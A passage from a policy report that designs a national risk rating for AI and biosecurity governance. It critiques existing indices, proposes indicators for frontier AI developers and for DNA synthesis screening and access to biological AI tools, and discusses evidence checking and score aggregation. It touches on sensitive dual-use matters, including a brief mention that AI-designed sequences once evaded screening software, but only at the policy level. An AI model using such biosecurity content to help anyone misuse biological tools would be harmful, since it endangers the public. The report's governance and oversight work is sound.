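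The AGILE Index is based on the principle that a country's governance should match its level of AI development. But it also counts development itself as one of four pillars, with credit for patents, supercomputers and private investment, so a country can raise its score by building more AI without changing its rules. Zeng and colleagues also count freely downloadable models as a sign of effective governance, though a risk rating might well treat some of them as a danger.

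*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) focuses mainly on rights. Its 38 indicators include children's rights, labour protection, redress and the environment, but only one covers safety and security. The index deducts points for credible evidence that a government itself uses AI in unacceptable ways, such as mass surveillance, and the researchers found such evidence in 35 countries. They acknowledge that a government responsible for serious abuses can still score fairly well.

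The most useful result of this index for a risk rating is the gap between commitments and implementation. Of the 135 governments, 126 had made some commitment to responsible AI, but the researchers found evidence of implementation in only 55% of cases where a policy was active, and in 45% in developing countries. The data stop at the end of September 2025, so the index misses more than a year of new AI law.

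The OECD (2026) built its index around five recommendations to governments, covering research and development, the wider AI ecosystem, policy, skills and international cooperation. Much of the index concerns AI adoption. According to a summary by NRAT, a Ukrainian repository of academic texts, results for 2023 and 2024 differed markedly between countries and between parts of the index. The index covers only OECD members for now, so it leaves out China, a serious omission for anyone interested in frontier AI.

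All of these producers have some connection to the countries they rate. OECD member governments discussed the method and results of their own assessment. The first edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI covered South Africa, Canada and the United Kingdom, the home countries of its publisher and main funders. The Chinese connection is closer, because one scientist, Zeng Yi, leads both Chinese indices and co-leads the WIC programme that produced the readiness assessment. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax, Chinese companies that build AI models, also contributed to WIC's publication.

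None of this proves bias. The Global Index for AI Safety puts China third, and Zeng and colleagues attribute the change at the top of the AGILE Index to the United States' repeal of its main executive order on AI safety, which anyone can verify. But three assessments with the same lead scientist shouldn't count as three independent opinions. A new rating would be more credible if people from outside a country decided its score.

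### Countries that build frontier AI and countries that only use it

Some of WIC's 130 facts are much easier to establish in a country with its own AI companies. For example, a country can reach tier S on deployment controls only if it has domestic organisations that publish how they restrict what their models or systems can access. Ethiopia could have an excellent regulator and still fall short because nobody there builds such systems.

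A rating could reasonably use the same indicators for every country. This is simple, and raters don't have to decide which countries count as AI developers. A country without a frontier AI company today may have one in two years. Countries that only use AI also face much of the danger, and they need incident reporting and emergency plans as much as countries that develop it.

If every country is rated on the same indicators, a rater has no good way to handle questions that don't apply. Scoring them as "no" marks a country down for failing to supervise companies it doesn't have. Skipping them gives more weight to the other questions, so a government could look well prepared because the hardest ones were left out. Uniform indicators are also too lenient on the countries that matter most, because failing to test a frontier model could hurt people everywhere, while failing to train civil servants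 in AI mostly hurts the country concerned.

A better design would have a common core for every country and extra duties for those where companies build frontier AI. Levy Yeyati proposes something similar for adoption, with universal foundations and separate tracks for countries with different goals. For risk, the list might look like this:

| Indicator | Applies to | Closest published result |
|---|---|---|
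| Incident channel, legal duty to report, and a record of cases handled | All | Around a quarter of 24 countries |
| Power to suspend an AI system, including a foreign one | All | About a fifth have stable deployment controls |
| Emergency plan for AI, tested by an exercise or a real event | All | Around 40% have stable response arrangements |
| Agreement to exchange AI warnings with other countries | All | Fewer than 30% have stable sharing and exercise arrangements |
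| Public disclosure of the government's own AI systems | All | 18% of 135 countries require it |
| Compulsory safety assessment before release of a frontier model | Developers | No separate figure |
| Public body able to test frontier models | Developers | 9 of 40 countries had a safety institute in early 2025 |
| Duty on developers to report near misses | Developers | No separate figure |
| Rules on protecting models from theft and on releasing them for download | Developers | No figure |
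| Sharing of test results with countries that use the models | Developers | No figure |

The tests in the developer section would include one for whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Each country would get a result for the core, and developer countries would get a separate result for the developer section. Readers could then compare Ethiopia and the United States on the core without adjustment.

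One objection to a separate list for developer countries is that it creates two classes of states. It might also seem to confirm that frontier AI is those countries' business alone. Many governments already resent how a few countries shape AI policy. In a foreword to the Global Index on Responsible AI, Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, argues that poorer countries lack bargaining power more than skill, because they have to regulate technologies they depend on and can't yet replace. He warns against a system in which a few places set the standards and others bear the burden of compliance.

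This objection has some force, but the extra duties would fall on the more powerful group. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, lets five states keep weapons that it forbids to the rest. Here the countries with the most dangerous technology would have to meet the longer list, and no other country would lose the right to build anything.

Tying the duties to activities instead of naming countries would also help. A duty would apply wherever a company trains a frontier model, runs a data centre for such training or has its headquarters, and it would end when the activity stopped. A fixed list of developer countries would need an arbitrary cutoff, since the United States and China together account for about 60% of the large AI systems in the AGILE Index's data and the United Kingdom for about 5%. The list would also go out of date quickly. Some companies would create duties in two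 countries. For example, the Global Index for AI Safety lists Google DeepMind under the United Kingdom, but its parent company is American.

Countries that use AI but don't develop it should help decide what the developer section contains, because they bear part of the risk. The core should also give them credit for acting against foreign companies. WIC already records whether courts or regulators have ruled on foreign AI providers since 2024, and whether foreign services must pass a review before entering the market.

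### Why company grades don't belong in a country's score

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) rates AI developers rather than countries, with the help of an independent review panel. Such ratings are useful to customers and investors, and they often draw on the same public material a country rater would use, such as companies' safety policies.

Unlike company grades, a national rating should show whether the government would notice if a company stopped testing its models carefully, and whether it could do anything about it. A company can test carefully in a country with no AI law, but its next chief executive can stop. Company grades can still serve as an outside check on the national rating. If a government scores well on pre-release testing while the companies it supervises keep getting failing grades for safety, the raters should look again at how well it enforces its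 rules.

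## Where AI and biology overlap, and whether to give one score or two

Biologists use specialised AI tools to design proteins, predict how pathogens will behave and plan experiments. These tools speed up work on vaccines and medicines, but some could also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. General-purpose models add to the risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites controlled studies suggesting that AI systems give substantially more help with weapons development than the internet alone.

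A health index can miss this risk because most of its questions are about physical things such as laboratories, staff and stored pathogens. A country could guard every dangerous sample it holds while one of its universities posts a risky design tool online.

An AI index can miss the overlap between AI and biology because most AI rules are designed for chatbots. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, explains that these rules focus on filtering content and refusing harmful requests, whereas biological tools work directly on genetic sequences and protein structures. Many of these tools also need little computing power. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* warns that reporting rules based on computing power may therefore miss the most dangerous ones.

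The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of this kind, and researchers disagree about whether the Act covers specialised biological models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) examines this for one family of protein models. Until a regulator or court settles the question, a rater shouldn't give the EU credit for covering such models.

Researchers also disagree about how much the tools add to the danger. The ESM3 paper cites one group that thinks today's biological tools are unlikely to increase real-world risk, and others who think it highly likely that AI will make attackers more capable. This uncertainty is a reason to start with a few indicators instead of a third full index.

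### Five indicators for the overlap

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues treat general AI models, biological AI tools and DNA screening as separate prevention tasks, and a rating should probably score them separately too.

| Indicator | Applies to | Evidence for full credit | Evidence for part credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty to screen orders for synthetic genes | All countries | A law in force for every seller, with independent tests and penalties | Guidance, or a rule for some buyers only |
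| Oversight of specialised biological AI models | Countries where institutions develop them | A binding rule that applies before anyone makes physical material | A strategy that recognises the risk |
| Managed access to the riskiest tools | Countries where institutions develop them | Required checks on users, with a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal | Voluntary checks by some developers |
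| Government testing of general models for biological misuse | Countries where companies build frontier AI | A public body that tested models in the past year and published a summary | A testing body with no published results |
| Named agency responsible for both fields | All countries | A legal mandate, a budget and staff from both fields | A committee that meets occasionally |

Managed access means giving users different levels of access depending on the risk. NTI's framework for it combines risk levels for tools, tiers of access, and checks that users are legitimate. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,107 tools that found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easy it was to access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites another survey, in which only 3% of 375 biological tools had any safeguards.

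The deadline and the right of appeal are meant to protect legitimate scientists. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) notes that committees can take months to consider requests for sensitive data, and that researchers find it difficult or impossible to appeal.

NTI's *AIxBio = Big Promise + New Risks* recommends that countries investing in AI set up safety institutes with biosecurity as a core mission. These institutes would independently evaluate the safeguards that companies propose. Raters should ask the institutes which models they tested, when, and whether the developer changed anything as a result. They shouldn't ask for the test questions, which could be dangerous.

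A named agency matters because some safeguards depend on both AI developers and DNA suppliers. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a Google DeepMind prototype that watermarks AI-designed proteins to support suppliers' screening. If one ministry oversees AI companies and another oversees DNA suppliers, neither has a clear duty to make such a safeguard work.

### Gene synthesis screening in late 2026

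Companies make DNA to order, and laboratories can print it themselves on benchtop machines. Screening means checking both the requested sequence and the customer before supplying the DNA. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, call synthesis the key point for intercepting misuse, because it is where a digital design becomes physical material.

The table scores six jurisdictions on a possible scale: 0 for no rule in force, 1 for guidance, 2 for a rule that binds some buyers or sellers, and 3 for a law that binds every seller. The positions outside the United States come from Mehta and Hopkins and are as of about March 2026.

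| Jurisdiction | Position | Level |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Binding on recipients of federal life science funding, in stages | 2 once fully in force, in October 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance since October 2024 | 1 |
| European Union | Proposed law for all sellers, with adoption expected in 2027 | 0 |
| New Zealand | Bill before parliament, stalled over rules on genetic modification | 0 |
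| China | No national screening policy | 0 |
| India | No national screening policy | 0 |

The EU scores zero because its law is still only a proposal, so it can't yet stop any orders, and legislators can still weaken it. The score looks harsh given that the proposal includes audits and fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide revenue.

The US policy dates from 5 November 2026. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, grant recipients must buy only from certified suppliers, which must check customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will verify the screening software and test suppliers. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for it for up to five years.

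The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories. This is a large gap, since *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that 25% of human pathogen research in the United States has no federal funding. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports that US experts see two more weaknesses: the policy covers only new benchtop machines, and NIST may not get enough money to do its part. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to the whole market.

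The GHS Index has a yes-or-no question on whether DNA sellers must screen, but US policy puts the duty on buyers, so two careful researchers could give opposite answers for the US. A graded scale avoids this problem. It also lets countries without a DNA industry earn credit, because any government can require the laboratories it funds to buy from suppliers that screen.

A country's laws are also a poor guide to what its DNA suppliers do. China has no screening policy, yet large Chinese suppliers such as BGI have joined an international industry group and say they screen to its standards. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US customers buy 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, so a US rule can change what suppliers do in other countries. If Chinese suppliers screen because of a US rule, the Chinese government shouldn't get credit for it.

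Raters therefore need a separate measure of practice. In *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) suggest several, including the share of a country's suppliers that screen sequences and the share with a named person responsible for biosecurity. Worldwide, only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have screening arrangements that an outsider can identify, although others may screen without saying so. Even suppliers that screen can miss things. In one test that Zakaria and colleagues cite, most suppliers filled orders that should have raised concern.

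*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets targets for 2030 that would work as outcome indicators. More than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. But Monrad, Janika and Tessa also want disclosures to leave a bad actor unsure which suppliers might let an order through. A rating body should therefore publish only national totals, and in a country with one or two suppliers it should probably publish nothing about their performance.

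### Ratings of tools, and a first map of the rules

The most systematic assessment of biological AI tools is the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, which RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience produced in 2025. It rates tools, not countries. The researchers defined eight categories, such as protein engineering and vaccine design, and found 1,131 tools from 76 countries. They scored 57 of the most advanced on their misusable capabilities, their maturity and how easily people can get them.

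RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 tools were red, meaning high concern, and 15 were amber, meaning that someone should follow up case by case. The other 29 needed no immediate action. More than 60% of the red tools were open source, so new rules on managed access would do little about them, though the rules could still affect their successors. The share of red tools among these 57 can't be applied to all 1,131, because the 57 were at the frontier and not a random sample.

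In a country rating, the index would be most useful for deciding which governments to ask about oversight and managed access. The 57 tools came from 24 countries, far more than the number that build frontier AI. A country shouldn't lose points just for having such a tool, since that would punish good research, but its government should be able to show that somebody oversees it.

The index doesn't name the 57 tools, presumably to avoid helping anyone misuse them, so a rating body would need confidential access to the list. The planned successor to the index, RAND's Risk Index Observatory, might provide that access. RAND intends to update the observatory continuously and share summaries with the public and details with trusted governments.

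A small project in April 2026 took the next step and looked at national rules. Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues (2026), in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, mapped 14 US and four UK policy instruments onto protein engineering tools. They asked three questions about each instrument:

- What is its legal status?
- Does it apply to biological designs that an AI system generates?
- Does it create an enforceable duty or restriction, such as a licence or a report, before anyone makes physical material?

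No instrument in either country met the third test. The closest US rules apply when someone orders DNA or works with listed pathogens. The UK's biological security strategy recognises the risk of AI misuse but is not binding.

This isn't necessarily a failure of policy, because a government might reasonably decide to control the physical step, which is much easier to police than a design on a laptop. But that approach depends heavily on screening, and Zakaria describes work by Microsoft researchers in which AI-designed sequences got past the screening software of the time. A country that relies on controlling the physical step should at least have to show that it tests its screening against AI-generated designs.

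The pilot was a hackathon project, and its evidence is thin. The team used only public documents in English, gave no formal scores and had no independent legal check. Its list of 42 US and 11 UK models left out some influential ones. Parts of the map went out of date within months. In July 2026 the US government issued a new policy on high-risk life science research, which Baer (2026) describes in *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects*. In November it replaced the screening framework that the team had assessed. The main finding probably still holds for screening, because the replacement also applies only when someone buys or makes DNA.

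The three questions are still a good template. Two lawyers could answer them for most countries in a few days, and a yearly update would record changes like those in the United States.

### One score or two

Journalists can report a single national score in one line, and a head of government can't treat it as one ministry's problem. AI tools also make AI and biological risks harder to separate, so two scores are arguably misleading.

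The Global Governance Forum's *Global Catastrophic Risk Index* takes that argument much further by treating all catastrophic risks as connected. It scores countries in eight categories: governance, health, economics, gender equality, environment, education, business climate, and a mixed category covering demographics, technology and defence. The 2025/2026 edition has 109 indicators for 163 countries with about 98% of the world's population.

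This breadth has benefits. The index draws on data from bodies such as the World Bank and the United Nations, so it can cover poor countries without new fieldwork. It also includes conditions that affect any emergency, such as political stability. Haiti and Barbados, for instance, face very different risks largely because Barbados has working institutions and Haiti doesn't.

But a very wide index gives little information about any particular danger. The Forum covers health topics such as vaccination, health workers and child mortality, and it mentions AI mainly as a threat to jobs and equality and as a source of autonomous weapons. The results are also unsurprising, with Norway, Denmark, Sweden, Switzerland and Iceland least at risk and Yemen, Afghanistan, Haiti, South Sudan and Sudan most at risk. Denmark's government would learn almost nothing from these results about whether to require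 DNA screening.

A combined score for biology and AI would be much narrower, but it would have some of the same problems. A country with 80 for biology and 20 for AI would get the same average as one with 50 for each, though the two countries would need quite different improvements. The raters would also have to decide how many points for AI incident reporting are worth one point for laboratory security, and there is no good basis for that choice.

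Raters will also have to revise the AI questions often, and each revision would shift the combined score even if nothing had changed in a country's hospitals or laboratories. Separate scores would keep the biological scores comparable from year to year.

Two scores plus a short overlap module therefore seem better. The module would show a mark for each of the five indicators but no total, because three of them don't apply to most countries. The UK, for example, would probably do well on government testing, since its AI Security Institute evaluates frontier models for biological misuse. It would probably do badly on DNA screening, for which it has only guidance. DNA screening would move from the biological score to the module so that no country gets credit for it twice.

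The main drawback of giving two scores is that a government can advertise the better one and ignore the other. The rating body can limit this by always publishing both scores and the module together, on one page per country.

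## How the evidence is gathered and checked

Someone has to find the facts behind every score a country receives, and someone else has to be able to check them. Self-reports, expert visits and desk research are each prone to different errors, so a yearly rating would probably need all three.

### Self-reports

SPAR reports usually come from the National IHR Focal Point, the office each government designates for contact with WHO. Under WHO's *State Party Self-Assessment Annual Reporting Tool* (2021), an officer uses an online platform to pick one of five levels for each indicator. The officer also records which ministries took part and whether they met or only exchanged emails.

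A country can claim a level only if it also meets every condition of the levels below. On the indicator for laws, a country at level 1 hasn't mapped which of its laws are relevant to the International Health Regulations. At level 2 it has analysed them, at level 3 it has dealt with the gaps in the health sector, and at level 4 it has done so in all sectors. Level 5 adds regular revision based on exercises and real events. WHO counts a blank answer as zero.

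Governments put very different amounts of work into scoring themselves. Sierra Leone holds a yearly workshop of two or three days, according to *Improving global health security through implementation of the National Action Plan*. Officials from human health, animal health, the environment and national security discuss the evidence for each score in small groups, and then the full group agrees on the scores. In another country, a single official could fill in the form alone, and the scores would look equally reliable.

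Data collection starts in the second half of each year, according to WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005) SPAR second edition*. WHO then compiles the results for the World Health Assembly, its yearly meeting of member states in May, so the assembly is the effective deadline. For 2025, 191 of the 197 parties to the regulations reported, according to Ramakrishnan's *WHA79 Documents reveal fragmented nature of the WHO's Work in Health Emergencies* (2026).

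Submissions are checked only lightly. The platform flags likely data-entry errors, officers can explain their choices in comment boxes, and WHO staff review the submissions. *A Review and Future Directions for Global Public Health Security Assessment Tools* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, China CDC Weekly, January 2026) drew on 128 publications and found no robust verification. It concludes that governments can inflate their scores to protect their reputation or secure development funding, and that many report late because enforcement is weak. The review doesn't estimate how many governments inflate their scores, or by how much.

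Averages can also change because the set of countries reporting changes from year to year. *Progress on International Health Regulations (2005) core capacities*, a study of the Western Pacific, suggests that the region's average may have fallen between 2022 and 2023 because more low-scoring island countries reported. A rating body should therefore calculate trends only from countries that reported in both years being compared.

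WHO already holds some records that could be used to check governments' ratings of themselves. In 2025 it sent governments 255 requests to verify possible health events, and they answered only 61% within 24 hours. A government's focal point for WHO that gives itself top marks but regularly answers late has probably overrated itself. Raters would need these figures by country.

### Expert visits

After requesting a Joint External Evaluation (JEE), a government sends documents supporting its self-scores to WHO, and an international team visits for about a week, according to a summary from the National Academies. *Governing and Measuring Health Security* explains that the assessors come from a WHO roster and can't be nationals of the country being evaluated.

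In June 2025, a team of 11 experts from nine countries and eight organisations visited Vanuatu. WHO's *Joint external evaluation of the International Health Regulations (2005) core capacities* describes a week of discussions and site visits, after which the visitors and national experts agreed on the scores. Agreeing on scores together makes it easier for a government to accept the result, but it also gives officials a chance to bargain over a score they dislike.

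By mid-2026, WHO had counted 193 missions to 126 countries, with 11 more in preparation. Some countries have had several. Yemen had two in 2023, one in Aden and one in Sanaa, according to the mission list in WHO's *Joint External Evaluation*. Most of the early volunteers were low- and middle-income countries, but the United States had a mission in September 2024 and South Korea had one in August 2025.

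Reports can take months to publish. Experts visited Laos in March 2025, and WHO's *Joint external evaluation of the International Health Regulations (2005) core capacities* (2025) for that country came out in November. *The institutional afterlife of a pandemic*, an article on Zimbabwe, had to use the government's own scores because the report on a September 2025 visit was still unpublished. Some reports take much longer or may never appear. Of the 115 countries that had completed a JEE by October 2022, 103 had published reports, according to *Key features of sustainable capacities for risk communication in health emergencies*.

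Cheng and colleagues find that expert scores are less reliable because assessors differ in professional background, in how they interpret indicators and in how they approach the work. They also report that some governments deliberately underscore themselves before an outside review. These governments may want to leave room for visible progress later or to strengthen a request for aid.

### How far the two sets of scores differ

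The best comparison comes from WHO staff. *Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity* (Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues, 2026) covers 93 states that completed both assessments in the same year. It matches indicators that measured the same thing, giving 1,445 pairs of scores from 108 assessments between 2016 and 2023. On a scale of 0 to 100, self-scores were 13.2 points higher on average.

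| Period | Assessments | Average excess of self-scores |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | 52 | 20 points |
| 2018–2020 | 31 | 8 points |
| 2022–2023 | 22 | 6 points |

(The other three assessments took place during the pandemic, too few for a useful average.)

The gap may have narrowed without governments becoming more honest. The questionnaire used in the first period didn't have the five levels, so part of the 20-point gap comes from comparing different scales. WHO later made the wording of the two tools more similar. In the last period, 25 of 28 indicators showed no statistically significant difference, but with only 22 assessments, a real difference could easily go undetected.

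The six-point gap could also be too low for countries in general. Every government in the sample had experts visiting in the same year, which may have made its self-report more cautious than that of a government expecting no visit.

Bishowkarma and colleagues found the largest disagreements among countries with middling scores, between 40 and 80. This is partly because scores near either end of the scale have less room to differ. They also suggest that officials may count a capacity because it exists, while visiting experts look for evidence that it works. A rating body with few staff should probably accept low self-scores and spend its time checking claims of level 3 or 4.

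Another comparison, *An ecological study on the association between International Health Regulations*, found correlations of 0.51 to 0.79 between matched indicators. Self-reports therefore help show which countries are strong or weak, but they are much too rough to distinguish countries whose scores are a few points apart.

### Desk research and the meaning of "No"

Between June 2025 and January 2026, researchers at Economist Enterprise, including country experts who knew the necessary languages, searched laws, official websites, academic work and news reports for the AHS Index. Brown University then reviewed the preliminary results with the University of Tunis El Manar and the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg. Brown co-produces the index, so including the two African universities makes the review somewhat more independent. Reviewers should still not take part in decisions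 about their own country.

The GHS Index team says it uses only public sources to spare officials another questionnaire and to encourage governments to publish information. Using public sources also lets anyone repeat the search. But the team acknowledges that public documents rarely show details such as how active a working group is.

The team also rescored earlier years so that changes to the questions wouldn't be mistaken for changes in countries. For four questions, it assumed that a country without a capacity in 2026 hadn't had it in 2019 or 2021 either. Those four questions therefore can't show a decline, even if a government abolished the body concerned. A yearly rating would avoid this by saving a dated copy of the evidence each time.

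The World Internet Conference (WIC) has stricter written rules for its AI assessment. For each yes-or-no fact, researchers record the publishing body, title, date, address and supporting evidence. They may use news reports as leads, but they must base the judgement on primary sources. "No" means they found no evidence in the listed sources, and WIC warns that this doesn't prove the arrangement doesn't exist.

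Under the same rules, researchers can't count a rule as carried out just because a country has adopted it. They need a record of action, such as an enforcement decision or an exercise.

Evidence of action is harder to find than evidence of plans. *From Preparedness to Documented Operational Readiness*, a study of public documents on European health security, examined 21 observations about exercises and learning. Ten included evidence of a policy and 13 included evidence of an established mechanism, but only seven included evidence of a completed exercise and only one included evidence of a real event. Some observations fell into more than one group. Raters should state which kind of evidence supports each mark.

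### Who loses points for silence

The rule that missing evidence counts as "No" most disadvantages countries that publish little. Cheng and colleagues find that low- and middle-income countries often leave preparedness plans unpublished or publish them only in part, which lowers their GHS Index scores. A health ministry may have a good plan but no staff to maintain a website.

WIC's list of sources may also introduce bias. Its researchers look for safety research in the databases DBLP and arXiv, and for testing tools on GitHub and Hugging Face. A country whose institutes publish elsewhere in their own language could look less active than it is.

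The rule also penalises governments that keep biosecurity measures secret for good reason. For example, an inventory of which laboratories hold anthrax and how they guard it would help a thief. But a government can usually publish the law that requires the inventory and the name of the agency that keeps it, and raters should ask it to make public no more than that.

It would help to split "No" into "absent", for when a source shows that the arrangement doesn't exist, and "not found". Governments could then see a draft and have perhaps six weeks to supply missing documents. For secret measures, two or three vetted reviewers from other countries could read the document on site, and the rating body would publish the mark as "confirmed in confidence".

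Without this procedure, a careful government would get the same mark as one that does nothing. But readers would have to take marks given under the procedure on trust, and some governments would try to use it to hide weak rules. The rating body should therefore allow it for only a few indicators and publish how often each country uses it.

### What a yearly cycle can bear

Expert visits are too infrequent to support a yearly rating of every country. WHO helped 21 countries complete a Joint External Evaluation (JEE) in 2024, according to its report *Strengthening the global architecture for health emergency prevention, preparedness, response and resilience* (2025). At that pace, evaluating all 197 parties to the International Health Regulations once would take more than nine years, about twice the recommended interval of four to five years.

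Desk research is more manageable if the list of questions is short. The AHS Index needed more than 10,000 answers for Africa alone. Rating 195 countries on about 20 indicators would take roughly 3,900 answers, plus extra for indicators that break down into several questions. Researchers would also need to work in more languages.

The yearly work should concentrate on facts that can change within a year:

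| Kind of fact | How quickly it changes | Yearly evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and agencies' powers | At any time | Official text, with the date it took effect |
| Exercises and real responses | Every year | Dated report with lessons and follow-up |
| Preparedness budgets | Every year | Budget documents, and later the amount spent |
| Incident reporting and response times | Continuously | Dated records from the responsible office |
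| Hospital capacity and workforce | Slowly | Latest available figure, labelled with its year |

Self-reports could fill gaps in this evidence if governments expected some of their answers to be checked. For example, the rating body could choose three answers at random from each country every year and ask for the documents behind them. Checking these roughly 600 sets of documents would cost far less than visiting all 197 countries. Experts could then make earlier visits to countries whose documents don't support their answers.

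### Automated tracking of laws

Software can make it much easier to notice new laws. Ria, a software engineer in Chile, runs an open-source map of AI governance in 196 countries. On the first of each month, an automated process uses the AI model Claude to update research on countries whose records are old or based on little evidence. The process scores them against written definitions, drawing on the OECD's policy database where it has entries. Users can see the reasoning and sources, and the project keeps earlier versions of the data.

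This is impressive for a project run by one person, and a rating body could use something similar to find changes between editions. But the monthly refresh searches a country again only if enough time has passed since the last search, so it can miss a major law passed a week after that search.

Ria discloses other weaknesses. Nobody audits the scores, and the model can misread or miss material, especially in multilingual countries. The top score also represents the two or three most advanced jurisdictions at the time, so a country's score can fall even if its laws don't change. A rating body should instead use fixed standards and revise them only at announced intervals.

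Such a system is safest when it only raises alerts and a lawyer who reads the language decides whether the score should change. The lawyer would catch most false alarms, such as a bill misclassified as a law in force, but not the laws that the model missed. To estimate how many it misses, researchers would have to search for legal changes in a random sample of countries for which the system reported none.

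Automated tracking can find a law on laboratory security within days of publication, but it is of little use for facts that aren't in public documents, such as whether laboratories lock their freezers.

### Findings for the government alone

Some evidence would help attackers more than readers. A useful test is whether publication would help someone choose a target or a method. By that test, the government should privately receive:

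- the names of laboratories with weak locks, poor inventories or unvetted staff;
- unrepaired flaws in AI systems that run public services, and weaknesses in how a developer protects its model files;
- details of which dangerous DNA orders got past a supplier's screening;
- exercise results that show how an attacker could disable an emergency service.

A missing law doesn't belong on this list, because attackers can find the gap as easily as researchers can, and publicity may help get a law passed. National scores on staff vetting are harder to decide, since a zero could point attackers to an easy target. But so few countries show any evidence of vetting that a zero does little to narrow an attacker's choice.

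Governments can already use SPAR to send WHO the findings of exercises and reviews for internal use only. WHO also runs a secure site for national focal points, where it posted updates on 88 health events in 33 countries in 2025. A rating body could use a similar site for its private findings, open only to the government concerned and a few named reviewers.

Governments will be tempted to call embarrassing findings dangerous to publish, so the reviewers should decide what stays private. Each finding should have a deadline for fixing the problem, and the country's public page should show how many fixes are overdue without describing the problems.

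## How evidence becomes a score

Once researchers have checked the facts about a country, they turn them into numbers, put the numbers on one scale, decide how much each should count, and combine them. Each step involves choices that evidence can't fully settle, and these choices can change which country ranks higher. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes the usual methods and their weaknesses.

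### From facts to numbers

SPAR has the simplest scoring rule. WHO divides the level a government picks for each indicator by five, so level 3 becomes 60% and level 4 becomes 80%. A capacity's score is the average of its indicators, so a capacity with two indicators at those levels scores 70%.

Anyone can check this sum, but the rule treats every step as equally large. A government that moves from level 1 to level 2 on health laws by analysing them gains the same 20 points as one that moves from level 4 to level 5 by revising them regularly. The lowest level also earns 20% rather than zero. If WHO spread the five levels evenly from 0 to 100, levels 3 and 4 would become 50 and 75, and their average would be 62.5 instead of 70, with no change in the answers or their weights.

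For each of 17 policy topics in the Global Index on Responsible AI, Adeleke and colleagues award up to 16 points for policy documents and up to 6 for government initiatives. The strongest documents start at 12 points, a guideline at 7 and a draft at 1. A document loses 10% of its points if it exempts defence and security. If a country's only document on a topic covers just the state or just private actors, the points are usually halved.

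Excluding small bonuses, a guideline supported by three initiatives scores 13 points, while a binding law with no initiatives scores 12. This is defensible in an index meant to reward implementation, but many lawyers would rank the law higher.

### Putting indicators on one scale

Hospital beds and days taken to report an outbreak have different units, so raters convert them to a common scale. The usual method is min-max normalisation:

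score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

For an indicator where a high value is bad, such as reporting time, the rater subtracts the result from 100.

Suppose 35% of a country's laboratory staff have had biosafety training, and the figures for all countries range from 10% to 60%. The country scores 100 × (35 − 10) ÷ (60 − 10) = 50.

This formula assumes that each extra percentage point is worth the same, and that the best and worst countries make sensible end points. One extreme value can leave all the other countries with nearly the same score. The OECD handbook also warns that when countries barely differ, the formula exaggerates the differences. If every country had trained between 90% and 95% of its staff, the scores would still run from 0 to 100.

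A country's min-max score can also fall from one year to the next only because another country has improved. If the worst country rises from 10% to 20%, the score of a country at 35% drops from 50 to 37.5, though its laboratories have not changed. Fixed end points avoid this problem. Adeleke and colleagues use them for their own policy points, which are always scaled from 0 to 22, but use the best and worst observed values for most data from other organisations. A new rating should fix the end points wherever a recognised target exists, such as one field epidemiologist per 200,000 people.

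The new African health scores are not comparable with the old worldwide ones because the GHS Index team took the end points for all its African scores, including those for 2019 and 2021, from Africa alone. In the invented example, if 60% were the best figure in Africa and 100% the best in the world, the same laboratories would score 50 on the African scale and 28 on the world scale.

The change of scale probably matters most for quantities such as staff numbers, since a yes-or-no answer can score 0 or 100 whatever group of countries is compared. The team would have to score the other 141 countries again to find out whether Africa is catching up with the rest of the world.

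### Adding the scores up

Most indices use a weighted arithmetic mean. The rater multiplies each score (s) by its weight (w) and adds the results, with weights that sum to 1:

arithmetic total = (w₁ × s₁) + (w₂ × s₂) + …

The main alternative is a weighted geometric mean. The rater raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results:

geometric total = s₁^w₁ × s₂^w₂ × …

With two equally weighted scores, the geometric mean is the square root of their product.

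Two hypothetical countries show how much the method matters. Country A scores 70 on biology and 40 on AI, and country B scores 50 on biology and 58 on AI.

| Method | Country A | Country B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, equal weights | 55 | 54 | A |
| Arithmetic, 40% biology and 60% AI | 52 | 54.8 | B |
| Geometric, equal weights | 52.9 | 53.9 | B |

Under the arithmetic method, A loses its lead when the weight on biology drops below about 47%. No expert could show that the right weight is 50% rather than 45%, so A's lead with equal weights means very little.

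In an arithmetic mean, strength in one area makes up for weakness in another at a constant rate. With equal weights, a one-point gain on biology offsets a one-point loss on AI. With 40% on biology and 60% on AI, a point on AI is worth one and a half points on biology. People usually choose weights to show how important something is, but the OECD handbook points out that in both formulas the weights work as rates of exchange.

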